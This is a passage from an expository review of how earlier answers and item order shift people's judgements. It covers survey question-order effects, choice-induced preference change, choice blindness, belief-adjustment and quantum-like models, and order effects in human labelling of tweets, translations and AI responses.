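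Smith made a similar search of more than 500 items in the 1988 and 1989 General Social Surveys and found 11 or 12 probable effects, averaging 7.5 points. The largest was on whether most people can be trusted, where trust was 11 points lower after questions about controlling crime. After adjustment for the sample design, only about 3% of the comparisons were statistically significant, fewer than the 5% that chance could produce, so Smith looked mainly for differences that went in the same direction in other years.

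Smith estimated from the two searches that an unplanned effect might occur once in every 40 to 60 questions. This is probably too low, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other. The rate is probably even higher in human feedback, where raters answer closely related questions all the time.

Smith also found that broad or vaguely worded questions are more vulnerable to order effects. People answering a broad question cannot review everything relevant, so they rely on whatever comes to mind, and earlier questions can change how they interpret vague wording. Earlier questions have less influence when people already have an answer, such as their age or a favourite food they settled on long ago. A rater's score for overall quality should therefore be much more vulnerable than a judgement of whether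 a reply is in the right language.

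## Does giving an answer change what a person thinks?

When interviewers ask people whether Clinton is honest and then ask the same about Gore, the two answers could be linked in at least three ways. The question about Clinton may remind people of something they then consider when judging Gore. People may remember what they said about Clinton and want the next answer to match it. Or saying that Clinton is honest may change their opinion, perhaps by making a vague impression more definite, so that they are in a different state of mind when asked about Gore.

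These explanations predict different things. If the question about Clinton works only as a reminder, reading it should affect people as much as answering it. If people want to match an earlier answer, the effect should appear only in those who gave one and remember it, and their later answer should move towards it. If answering changes the opinion itself, the change should remain after people forget what they said, and it need not make the two answers more alike.

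Answering a question may change what a person thinks, because people often have no opinion until someone asks. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering instead of recalling it from memory. Paul Slovic set out this view in a 1995 article. Someone who has never wondered which of two art prints is nicer has nothing to recall, so their first answer may also be their first opinion. However, a constructed preference may not last, and the same person could form a different one ten minutes later.

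### Rating an item and only seeing it

The most direct way to separate these explanations is to show everyone the same item but have only some people judge it. Lee White, Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues did this in laboratory experiments published in 2014 and 2015. Participants saw pairs of items, such as smartphone advertisements or celebrity faces, one that made a good impression and one that made a bad one. They always rated the second item. They also rated the first in the double-rating condition, but only looked at it in the single-rating condition.

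Rating the first item pushed people's rating of the second further from their rating of the first. People rated a poor advertisement lower after rating a good one than after only seeing the good one, and they rated a good advertisement higher after rating a poor one. The researchers call this the evaluation bias.

Giving an answer therefore does not always make the next answer more similar to it. A wish to be consistent does not explain why people would rate the second item further from the first. A simple reminder does not explain the result either, since everyone saw both items, although people may look more carefully at something they have to rate. The researchers leave open whether rating an item makes people more aware of it.

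White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, looked for the same effect in a real survey. In four experiments, 868 managers and other professionals from 84 organisations answered 94 questions about their employer. For the double ratings, the researchers asked people to consider how the organisation was doing overall, then to rate on seven-point scales their feelings about it and about their business unit's strategy. In the single-rating condition, they read the same request but rated only the strategy. Everyone went through both conditions, with 88 other questions in between, and so rated the strategy twice.

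The researchers could not know in advance which of the two each person would rate higher, so they sorted people afterwards by their answers in the double-rating condition. The table gives the average ratings of strategy in the first experiment, which had 240 participants.

| Rating of the organisation compared with strategy | People | Strategy, single rating | Strategy, double rating |
|---|---|---|---|
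| Higher | 41 | 5.15 | 4.46 |
| Lower | 97 | 5.35 | 5.91 |
| Equal | 102 | 5.65 | 5.53 |

People who rated the organisation higher than the strategy gave the strategy a lower rating when they rated the organisation first (d = −0.69). People who rated the organisation lower than the strategy gave the strategy a higher rating in that order (d = 0.55). The statistic d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, and values of this size are usually considered moderate. The other three experiments showed the same pattern. White and colleagues also report changes of 1.29 to 1.86 points, but these larger figures seem to include only the people whose ratings moved in the predicted direction.

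The sorting could have produced this pattern without any effect of answering. Suppose someone's steady opinion of the strategy is a 5, but they sometimes answer 4 and sometimes 6. They rate the organisation 5. If they give the strategy a 4 in the double-rating condition, the researchers count them among those who rated the organisation higher. In the single-rating condition the same person will give the strategy a 5 on average, so rating the organisation seems to have lowered the strategy's rating by a point. If they instead answer 6 in the double-rating condition, rating the organisation seems to have raised it by a point.

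White and colleagues considered this worry but rejected it, arguing that a person's rating of the strategy being below their rating of the organisation does not show how it compares with their other rating of the strategy. But the two comparisons are related, because an unusually low rating of the strategy is more likely to fall below the rating of the organisation. They also simulated random noise, but to check whether it would hide a real effect, not whether it would create a false one.

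Across all 240 people, the average rating of the strategy was 5.44 in the single-rating condition and 5.50 in the double-rating condition. Noise alone would produce a difference this small, though two real effects in opposite directions could also cancel out. The laboratory experiments are better evidence for the evaluation bias, because the researchers had established beforehand which items made a good impression.

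Another experiment compares everyone's decisions instead of sorting people. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe a 2009 study in which people learned to recognise "good guys" and "bad guys" from the shape of their faces and then decided whether to attack or withdraw. When shown faces that were probably bad guys, people attacked 69% of the time if they only had to decide what to do, and 59% of the time if they first had to say whether the face was good or bad.

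Everyone saw the same kinds of faces, so the ten-point difference came from having to categorise them. It is also hard to explain as consistency, because even when people had just called a face bad, they attacked only 63% of the time, less often than people who had not categorised it. Perhaps categorising the face made people think more carefully about the decision. The experiment shows that an earlier answer can change a later decision, but not that people's opinions of the faces changed.

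### Do people come to like what they choose?

Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment started a large body of research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In these experiments, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they liked about equally, and then rate or rank them all again. Usually the chosen item rises and the rejected item falls. Psychologists call this spreading and traditionally explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's preferences. Someone who has turned down an attractive art print can reduce the discomfort by deciding it was less attractive than they had thought.

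Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two items the same rating usually still likes one more than the other. They will tend to choose the item they already liked more, and to rate it higher the second time. Researchers who sort items into "chosen" and "rejected" are therefore partly sorting them into items that the person underrated at the start and items that the person overrated.

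The clearest example comes from an experiment with four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). The researchers took three items that a participant seemed to like equally and offered a choice between two of them. They then offered a choice between the rejected item and the third. Children picked the rejected item only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had probably made them like it less. When the researchers instead gave children one of the first two items without letting them choose, the children picked the other over the third item 53% of the time.

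Chen and Risen showed that the expected figure was about a third, not 50%. Suppose a child has a slight but stable preference among items A, B and C. There are six possible orders of preference. If the child chooses A over B, three remain: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. The child prefers C to B in two of these three, so even without any change of mind, the child should pick B over C about a third of the time. This is close to the 37% that the researchers observed.

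Chen and Risen then tested their objection with eighty students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Among students who chose between the rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who had not yet chosen, the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

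In the first study, participants knew they would probably not receive the print they chose, so they may have had little reason to justify the choice. In a second study, all 100 students knew they would receive their chosen print. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came between the two rankings and by 0.94 places when it came after both (p = .06). About half of the apparent effect therefore occurred even when students had not yet chosen, and the evidence that choosing caused the other half was weak.

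In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) used a computer to simulate participants with fixed preferences, adding random noise to their ratings and choices. Ratings of chosen items still rose and ratings of rejected items still fell, as in the real experiments. This spreading was also larger after a choice between two similar items than after an easy choice. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, so it had looked like good evidence that people were justifying difficult decisions.

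Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. This weakens the claim that the old design must produce spreading, but not the evidence that it can, because the students' prints moved apart before the students made a choice.

Researchers have since used designs that avoid the problem. Chen and Risen compared people who chose after the first rating but before the second with people who chose after both. Others have had people choose without knowing what the options are, so that the choice cannot reveal a preference. According to White and colleagues, a 2010 study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan found that such blind choices changed people's later preferences, but choices a computer made for them did not.

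*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the problem. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that journals had published only the successful studies. Choosing something therefore seems to raise a person's later rating of it, though many of the older studies cannot show by how much.

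It is harder to tell whether people like the item more or are only matching their rating to a choice they remember. Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2001 that people with amnesia also showed spreading. People can hardly match a choice they have forgotten, so this would be strong evidence against matching if the study had not used the original design, which can produce spreading whether or not people remember what they chose.

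### People who defend answers they did not give

Researchers can also make people believe they gave an answer they did not give. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

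The result shows that people do not always know what they chose a few seconds earlier, and that they can make up their reasons afterwards. It does not show that their preferences changed, so in a later experiment people chose between the same faces a second time and rated how attractive each face was. After a swap, people were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, and they rated it as more attractive.

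Chen and Risen's objection does not explain this result. People had originally rejected these faces, so a stable preference would make them reject the faces again. The experiment also separates making a choice from believing that one made it, and the belief seems to have mattered more. If the original choice had mattered more, people should have become fonder of the face they actually chose. The result fits the idea that people match later answers to what they remember of earlier ones, even when they remember wrongly.

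Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment on political attitudes during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Voters filled in a questionnaire on twelve issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly changed some answers so that the overall score put the voter on the opposite side, then asked the voter to explain the answers. Voters noticed no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% of voters accepted the false overall score as their own.

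The researchers concluded that up to 48% of the voters were willing to consider switching sides afterwards. That figure exaggerates the effect of the false answers because it includes people who were already undecided at the start. The voters stated their final intention just after defending the false answers, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues changed people's answers on political issues and asked about the same issues again a week later. People's answers had still moved towards the false ones, and considerably further among those who had been asked to give arguments for the false answers. A person who comes up with reasons for an answer may remember it better, but may also be persuaded by the reasons. Being persuaded would be a real change of opinion, and it would depend on explaining the answer as well as giving it.

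### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists have also tried to describe the effect of answering mathematically. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992 to explain how people revise a belief as evidence comes in, such as a juror's belief that a defendant is guilty. The basic equation is:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

The evidence is a number that measures how strongly an item supports or contradicts the belief, and the reference point is what the person compares that number with. The weight determines how far the belief moves.

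A juror who states a belief after every witness adjusts their last judgement each time, while a juror who gives only one verdict at the end combines all the evidence and adjusts their belief once. They can reach different conclusions from the same evidence in the same order. In their review of earlier experiments, Hogarth and Einhorn noted that judging after every piece of evidence can give the latest piece more influence, while judging once at the end can give the earliest more.

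White and colleagues adapted the model to explain the evaluation bias. In their version, impressions run from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and the reference point is the person's current impression. A bad item's weight equals the current impression, so it lowers a high impression more than a low one. A good item's weight is 1 minus the current impression. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and sees a good item worth 0.9, then a bad one worth 0.1. The good item gets a weight of 0.5, and the bad item gets a larger weight because the good item has raised the person's impression.

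If the person rates both items, the first rating is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.70, and the second is 0.70 + 0.70 × (0.1 − 0.70), or 0.28. If the person rates only the second item, White and colleagues assume that the adjustment starts from 0.5 and depends only on that item. The rating is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5), or 0.30, so rating the good item first makes the bad one look slightly worse.

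However, the direction of the bias depends on the values assigned to the items. If the good item is worth 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.36 after two ratings and 0.35 after one, so the bias reverses slightly. White and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation bias would be hard to predict from this model in advance, and in 2014 they applied it in a way that predicted no difference. The model can describe the effect of answering, but a result in either direction would hardly count against it.

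### The quantum question model

Wang and Busemeyer developed a model in which answering always changes a person's state of mind unless that state already matches the answer completely. They took its mathematics from quantum theory because physicists had already worked out how to calculate probabilities when one measurement affects the next. They say their research is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer. In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) call such models "quantum-like" to avoid suggesting that they describe quantum physics in the brain.

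In the simplest version, an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper represents what a person thinks. Each question has two lines at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The probability of a yes is the square of the distance from the arrow's base to the point where a perpendicular from its tip meets the yes line. When the person answers, the arrow turns to lie along the line for that answer, and the next question starts from there.

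Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with invented numbers for the questions about Clinton and Gore. The arrow reaches 0.8367 towards yes and 0.5477 towards no along the Clinton lines. Squaring these gives a 0.70 probability of calling Clinton honest and a 0.30 probability of not doing so. The arrow reaches 0.9789 towards yes along the Gore lines, which gives a 0.96 probability of calling Gore honest. Each probability applies when that question is asked first.

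The yes lines for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart. After a person says yes about Clinton, the arrow lies on the Clinton yes line, and its length along the Gore yes line is about 0.71. The probability of then saying yes about Gore is the square of that length, 0.50. It is also 0.50 after a no about Clinton, because the Clinton no line is also 45 degrees from the Gore yes line. When the Gore question comes second, the total probability of a yes to it is therefore 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50. When the Clinton question comes second, the total is 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50.

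In the example, the gap between the two men disappears when the question about each comes second, much as it shrank in the real poll. But both men lose support in the example, whereas Clinton gained support in the poll when his question came second.

A stricter test does not depend on choosing suitable numbers. Wang and Busemeyer proved that the model, including versions with more than two dimensions, always satisfies what they call the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For two yes/no questions A and B, it is:

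P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

The order of the questions can change how many people say yes to both or no to both, but the share who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 22.1% gave different answers when the Clinton question came first and 22.5% when the Gore question came first.

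The equality applies only if nothing except the first answer affects the second. In a 1999 poll about whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players in one order and 19% did in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers told people about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so people had new information when they answered the second question.

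In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 American national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. Inside Science reports that 66 of the surveys came from Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. If the equality holds, any rise in the share who say yes to A and no to B must come with an equal fall in the share who say no to A and yes to B. Across the surveys, the correlation between the two changes was −0.82, where a perfect match would give −1.

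The older experiments give mixed results. In the 1980 experiment on reporters, about one person in ten gave different answers to the two questions, whichever question came first, which fits the equality well. But Smith's figures for the 1979 abortion experiment imply that 29% gave different answers when the question about the woman who wants no more children came first, and 38% when it came second. With about 300 people in each order, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The change in order mostly turned two yes answers into one yes and one no, and the equality can hold in that case only if an equal number of people change in the opposite way.

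### Problems with the quantum explanation

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the simplest version of the model, in which a single line represents each answer. This version also predicts, as the worked example shows, that the probability of a yes about Gore after a yes about Clinton equals the probability of a yes about Clinton after a yes about Gore. But Wang and Busemeyer's figures for the real poll are 92% and 74%.

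The researchers applied several tests of this kind to 72 experiments, including nearly all of the surveys that Wang and colleagues used. The simplest quantum model failed in 65 of them. In the other seven, question order had no significant effect, so there was nothing for the model to explain. The worked example is therefore useful only as an illustration.

Versions with more dimensions can represent an answer by a plane or a larger space instead of a line, and they need not satisfy these further tests. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues did not test those versions, but they see the success of the QQ equality as a reason to develop them. They argue that anyone who proposes one should say exactly what it predicts, because passing one test does not show that the rest of the model is right.

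Researchers also disagree about what the QQ equality shows. In 2026, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still described it as a sign of "quantum-like structure" in judgement. However, *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary probability theory can account for the same survey data if the first question directly influences the second answer. The even-handedness experiments suggest how this could happen. If being asked about American reporters first leads people to admit both groups instead of refusing both, their two answers match in either order and the equality holds.

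The surveys also cannot show that answering the first question causes the order effect, as Wang and Busemeyer's model assumes. Everyone answered both questions, so the same data could result if just reading the first question reminded people of something that changed their answer to the second.

The standard quantum model also has difficulty with people's tendency to repeat their answers. Suppose someone says that Clinton is honest, answers the question about Gore, and is then asked about Clinton again. In the worked example, the person would repeat the first answer only half the time, because answering about Gore has moved the arrow. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argued that for many questions people can be expected to repeat their answer, and that the standard quantum model cannot explain this together with order effects.

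Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested whether asking about another issue in between makes answers to a repeated question less certain. They reported that it did, in a study with 325 people and twelve sets of issues. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, built a more general model that allows both order effects and exact repetition of answers. A repeated answer is weak evidence of a stable opinion, because a person who remembers saying yes may say yes again to be consistent.

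## Do raters' labels depend on what they labelled before?

Survey and laboratory experiments suggest that a rater's earlier labels could affect later ones, but most of these experiments were about subjects such as politicians, abortion and art prints. Researchers have also looked for order effects in labelling itself. Some varied the order of questions about one item, and others studied long runs of items.

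### Several questions about one item

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, compared ways of asking whether a tweet contains hate speech or offensive language. They had 1,007 people label 20 tweets each. Some chose the best fit from "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen. Others answered yes/no questions on separate screens, starting with either hate speech or offensive language. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe this design, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

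| Form | Hateful | Offensive | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Starting with hate speech produced more hateful labels and fewer offensive ones than the single screen, while starting with offensive language produced fewer of both. Kern and colleagues describe the reversed order as having the converse effect, but compared with the single screen, this is true only of the hateful labels.

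The reason may be that many raters never saw the second question. Those who started with hate speech were asked about offensive language only if they answered no, while those who started with offensive language were asked about hate speech only if they answered yes. The 33.8% must therefore be tweets that raters called offensive but not hateful, and altogether about 73% of answers to the offensive language question were yes.

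This design let raters skip the second question by answering yes when hate speech came first, or no when offensive language came first. Compared with the single screen, hateful labels rose by 5 points when hate speech came first, and unflagged tweets rose by 8 points when offensive language did, as expected if some raters were saving effort. Eckman and colleagues describe the same behaviour in surveys, where people learn to say no when a yes brings follow-up questions. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from question order alone.

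Kern and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by having every rater answer both questions about each tweet they labelled. They recruited 917 people to label up to 50 tweets each, from a set of 3,000, and randomly assigned each person to one of five forms.

| Form | Hateful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Each tweet for hate speech, then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
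| Each tweet for offensive language, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

When the two questions about a tweet came one after the other, their order made little difference. Offensive labels were almost equally common in both orders, and hateful labels were 1.4 percentage points less common when the question about hate came second. Kern and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. However, with about 9,000 labels per form, the standard error would be about 0.7 points even if every label were independent, so this is weak evidence of an order effect.

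Order mattered more when raters went through the whole batch twice. Offensive labels were 4.6 points less common on the second pass than on the first. Earlier answers about the same tweets probably didn't cause this drop, because an earlier answer should have the most influence when the second question follows immediately, and here up to 49 other tweets came in between. Kern and colleagues suspect that the drop was due to fatigue.

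Splitting the questions across screens had a larger effect than reversing their order. When raters answered both questions about each tweet in turn, the share of offensive labels rose by about 7 points. Raters using the single screen may have ticked one box and moved on, or focused on how the two categories differ. The hate speech button also always came first on that screen, and Kern and colleagues regretted not testing the opposite order.

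A conditional order effect could still exist without showing up in these averages if calling a tweet hateful made some raters more likely to also call it offensive and others less likely.

### Forms that ask for several scores

Developers often ask raters for several judgements of one AI response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. The tweet experiments suggest that developers should consider how much work each answer creates as well as question order. For example, raters may tick "harmful" less often if ticking it opens a box that asks for an explanation. Similarly, *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that people checking labels presented as AI suggestions corrected fewer of them when they had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

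Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, come closer to testing such a form. They had online workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one version, workers gave a single rating per task. In the other, they gave all five ratings together, with the criteria in random order.

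When workers gave all the ratings together, they were more lenient and their different ratings of the same text were more alike. Psychologists call the second tendency a halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking quality affects judgements of other qualities. An AI response might get a better harmlessness score because it is helpful, for example. But Ito and Kashima compared separate ratings with joint ones, and did not test whether asking for the overall rating first changes the others. They also ran the two versions at different times, and 137 of the 549 people who rated reviews took part in both, so practice could explain some of the difference.

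Correlated scores alone do not show a halo effect, because a well-written text may really be better in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), human scores for different qualities of student essays had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. A statistical adjustment intended to leave only the raters' halo reduced the correlations to between 0.00 and 0.26. Including AI judges in the same calculation raised the adjusted values for the same human raters to between 0.36 and 0.59, so the adjusted figures depend heavily on the method.

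Some procedures ask raters to be consistent. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), three postgraduates scored AI responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, then reviewed all their scores to keep their standards stable. Such a review can correct a standard that drifted during the task, but it can also lead raters to change a sound judgement because it looks inconsistent with their other scores. If the developer keeps only the final scores, nobody can tell which happened.

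### Many items in a row

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether raters' labels depend on the label they gave just before. They fitted this equation to existing datasets:

current label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × expert label + noise

The expert label represents what the item deserves. If raters judge each item on its own, the previous label adds no information and β1 is zero. A positive β1 means successive labels are more alike than the items justify, and a negative β1 means they are less alike. Statisticians call this dependence between successive values autocorrelation.

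Two of the datasets had yes/no labels. In one, raters judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, and in the other, which of two events happened earlier. Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second. The equation uses log odds for yes/no labels, so −0.57 means giving one label cuts the odds of giving it again by about 43%. For example, a rater who would choose a label half the time after giving the opposite one would choose it about 36% of the time after giving it once.

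Including careless raters hid this pattern. Across everyone who did the event task, β1 was positive (0.20) but not statistically significant. Mathur and colleagues suggest that some people gave every item the same label to finish quickly. Such labels look extremely consistent, although these raters may not have cared about consistency.

A third dataset, of emotion ratings for news headlines, showed no clear dependence among reliable raters. Each person rated several other emotions before returning to the same one for the next headline, which may have weakened any effect. The sample may also have been too small to detect one.

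In the fourth dataset, where raters scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, consecutive scores were positively correlated. For the most reliable raters, β1 was 0.030, so a score one standard deviation higher on one sentence went with a score 0.03 standard deviations higher on the next. For raters whose work had failed quality checks, β1 was 0.192. Among the reliable raters, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were learning to use the scale.

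### Why labels might alternate or repeat

Mathur and colleagues suggest that one reason raters alternate labels is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a short random sequence must reflect the overall proportions, so that a coin is "due" to land on tails after several heads. A rater who expects equal numbers of true and false items may lean towards true after labelling four items in a row false. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues that found evidence of this error in decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

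Contrast could also make labels alternate, because a good item raises the standard for the next one. The gambler's fallacy fits the event task better, though, since it is hard to see how one pair of events could make another pair look earlier or later by comparison.

Both explanations could apply to another finding from the 2022 tweet experiment. According to Eckman, Beck and colleagues, raters labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. The worse tweets may have made the moderate ones seem mild. Raters who had just called several tweets hateful may also have felt it was time for a different answer.

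Mathur and colleagues suggest that labels repeat because of anchoring, in which a rater starts from the previous score and adjusts it too little. Consistency pressure would also make successive labels more alike, as would a change in the rater's standard unrelated to the previous item. For example, a rater who feels generous for ten minutes will give a run of high scores even if no score influences the next.

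The translation result cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mathur and colleagues used the average score from at least 15 raters in place of an expert label. All of these raters had seen the same previous sentence, so the average already includes most of that sentence's shared effect on their scores. The value of 0.030 therefore mainly shows that raters who scored one sentence above average tended to score the next above average too. It probably understates the total effect of the sequence.

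### When every rater sees the same order

Developers often collect several labels for each item and average them, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. This works less well if everyone sees the items in the same order. The error in an average score then has two parts:

error in the average = shift caused by the shared order + average of raters' individual errors

Suppose all raters score translations in the same order, a poor translation lowers everyone's score for the next one by 0.2 points, and each rater also makes a random error of about 1 point. The random error in the average score is typically about 0.2 points with 25 raters and 0.05 with 400, but the shift remains 0.2. If the raters had seen the items in different orders, some would have scored this translation after a good one and others after a poor one, and much of the shift would have cancelled out.

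The translation data showed the shared-order problem. Mathur and colleagues found that, with one rater's scores, sentences that followed a high-scoring translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With the average of 15 raters, the gap was still 0.12. Some of the gap may be due to chance in how the about 1,200 sentences were ordered, but adding raters would not remove that either.

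Mathur and colleagues did not expect the ranking of whole translation systems to change much, because each system's sentences appeared at many points in the sequence. The scores of individual sentences are less reliable, which matters when developers train a model on them. Mathur and colleagues add that someone could exploit the effect by always placing one system's output after good translations.

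### A decline over fifty tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, used Kern and colleagues' data to test whether labels changed as raters worked through a batch of tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Each estimate comes from a straight line fitted to 44,550 labels.

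Beck and colleagues considered several explanations from social psychology and survey research. Earlier tweets might affect how raters see later ones, through contrast or its opposite, assimilation. Raters might also become tired or bored and settle for a good enough answer, or they might become more skilled. The decline should differ in a regular way between the five forms if the order of the two questions caused it. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of form and label, but with no clear pattern. The researchers therefore lean towards fatigue or boredom, but don't claim to have shown it.

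Fatigue does not obviously explain why raters would answer "no" more often, since answering "yes" took no more effort on the separate screens. They may instead have become used to offensive language and so raised their standard for calling something offensive. Raters saw a lot of such language, because 86% of the tweets Kern and colleagues chose had received a hateful or offensive label from at least one person in an earlier study.

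The decline may also be less certain than it looks. The researchers shuffled each batch of 50 tweets only once, so each tweet appeared in the same position for all of its roughly 15 raters. If unusually mild tweets were near the end by chance, raters would have labelled tweets there offensive or hateful less often even if order had no effect. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be if all the labels were treated as independent. If labels of the same tweet have a correlation of 0.4, a plausible but assumed value, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times larger. The decline in offensive labels would then be just over twice its standard error, and the decline in hateful labels about 1.5 times its own, which could easily be chance.

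### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the most relevant recent study, *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of AI responses to 20 prompts, either as text or as speech. The order of the prompts varied from person to person. Average ratings stayed stable from the first prompt to the last, while people became faster, which the researchers interpret as growing efficiency.

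The result suggests little general drift over short sessions, but it isn't conclusive. Among people who heard the responses, ratings could have changed by three or four points on the 100-point scale over the session, given the statistical uncertainty. A stable average also doesn't show that each judgement was independent of the one before. If a good response raised the next rating for some people and lowered it for others, the average could stay the same.

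Raters' labelling can change suddenly as well as gradually over a long task. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, noting among other things whether they found each passage annoying. One person's rate of "annoying" labels settled after the first fifth of the task. The other's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of recent papers labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. Gradual fatigue would not produce that pattern. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, so something other than the passage of time may have caused the change.

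*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts, and tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. This would be a contrast effect, though the paper gives no measurement of it. Each rater saw the texts in a separate random order, so such effects may explain some of the disagreement between raters.

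Other recent work treats changes within a rater as a source of error but doesn't measure order effects. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that divides labelling errors into parts due to the item, the rater and the occasion. When they applied it to labels of sentence pairs, the item accounted for the most variation, and the rater and the occasion for less. The model has no term for the previous item or label, so an order effect would appear as some kind of noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in a rater's state during a session may systematically distort preference labels, and proposes a way to audit for this.

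### Telling the causes apart

A developer could isolate consistency pressure by repeating White and colleagues' comparison with raters, asking a random half to label an item and the rest only to read it. The labelling studies by Mathur and colleagues and Beck and colleagues don't allow this comparison because everyone labelled every item.

Other causes call for different tests:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Useful test |
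|---|---|---|
| Consistency pressure | Later labels move towards the rater's own earlier ones | Have some raters label the earlier item and others only read it |
| Contrast | A label moves away from the previous item's quality | Randomly vary the previous item and keep the next one the same |
| Gambler's fallacy | A run of one label makes the other more likely | Vary the length of runs while keeping the items about equally extreme |
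| Fatigue | Accuracy falls and recovers after a rest | Give breaks at random times and include items with known answers |
| Learning | Accuracy rises and stays higher after a rest | Use the same breaks and known items |
| Shifting standard | One label becomes more or less common for similar items | Put items in random order and repeat some later |

Repeated items are especially useful when there is no correct answer. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), raters labelled texts for attempts to influence someone, then labelled the first 30 again at the end without seeing their earlier answers. A general rise or fall in the labels would suggest that the raters' standard had changed, while changes in both directions would look more like noise. However, raters may also label more manipulation because they have become better at recognising it. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tries to separate growing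 competence from noise and from a change in the rater's outlook, which is difficult without an outside measure of competence, such as agreement with experts.

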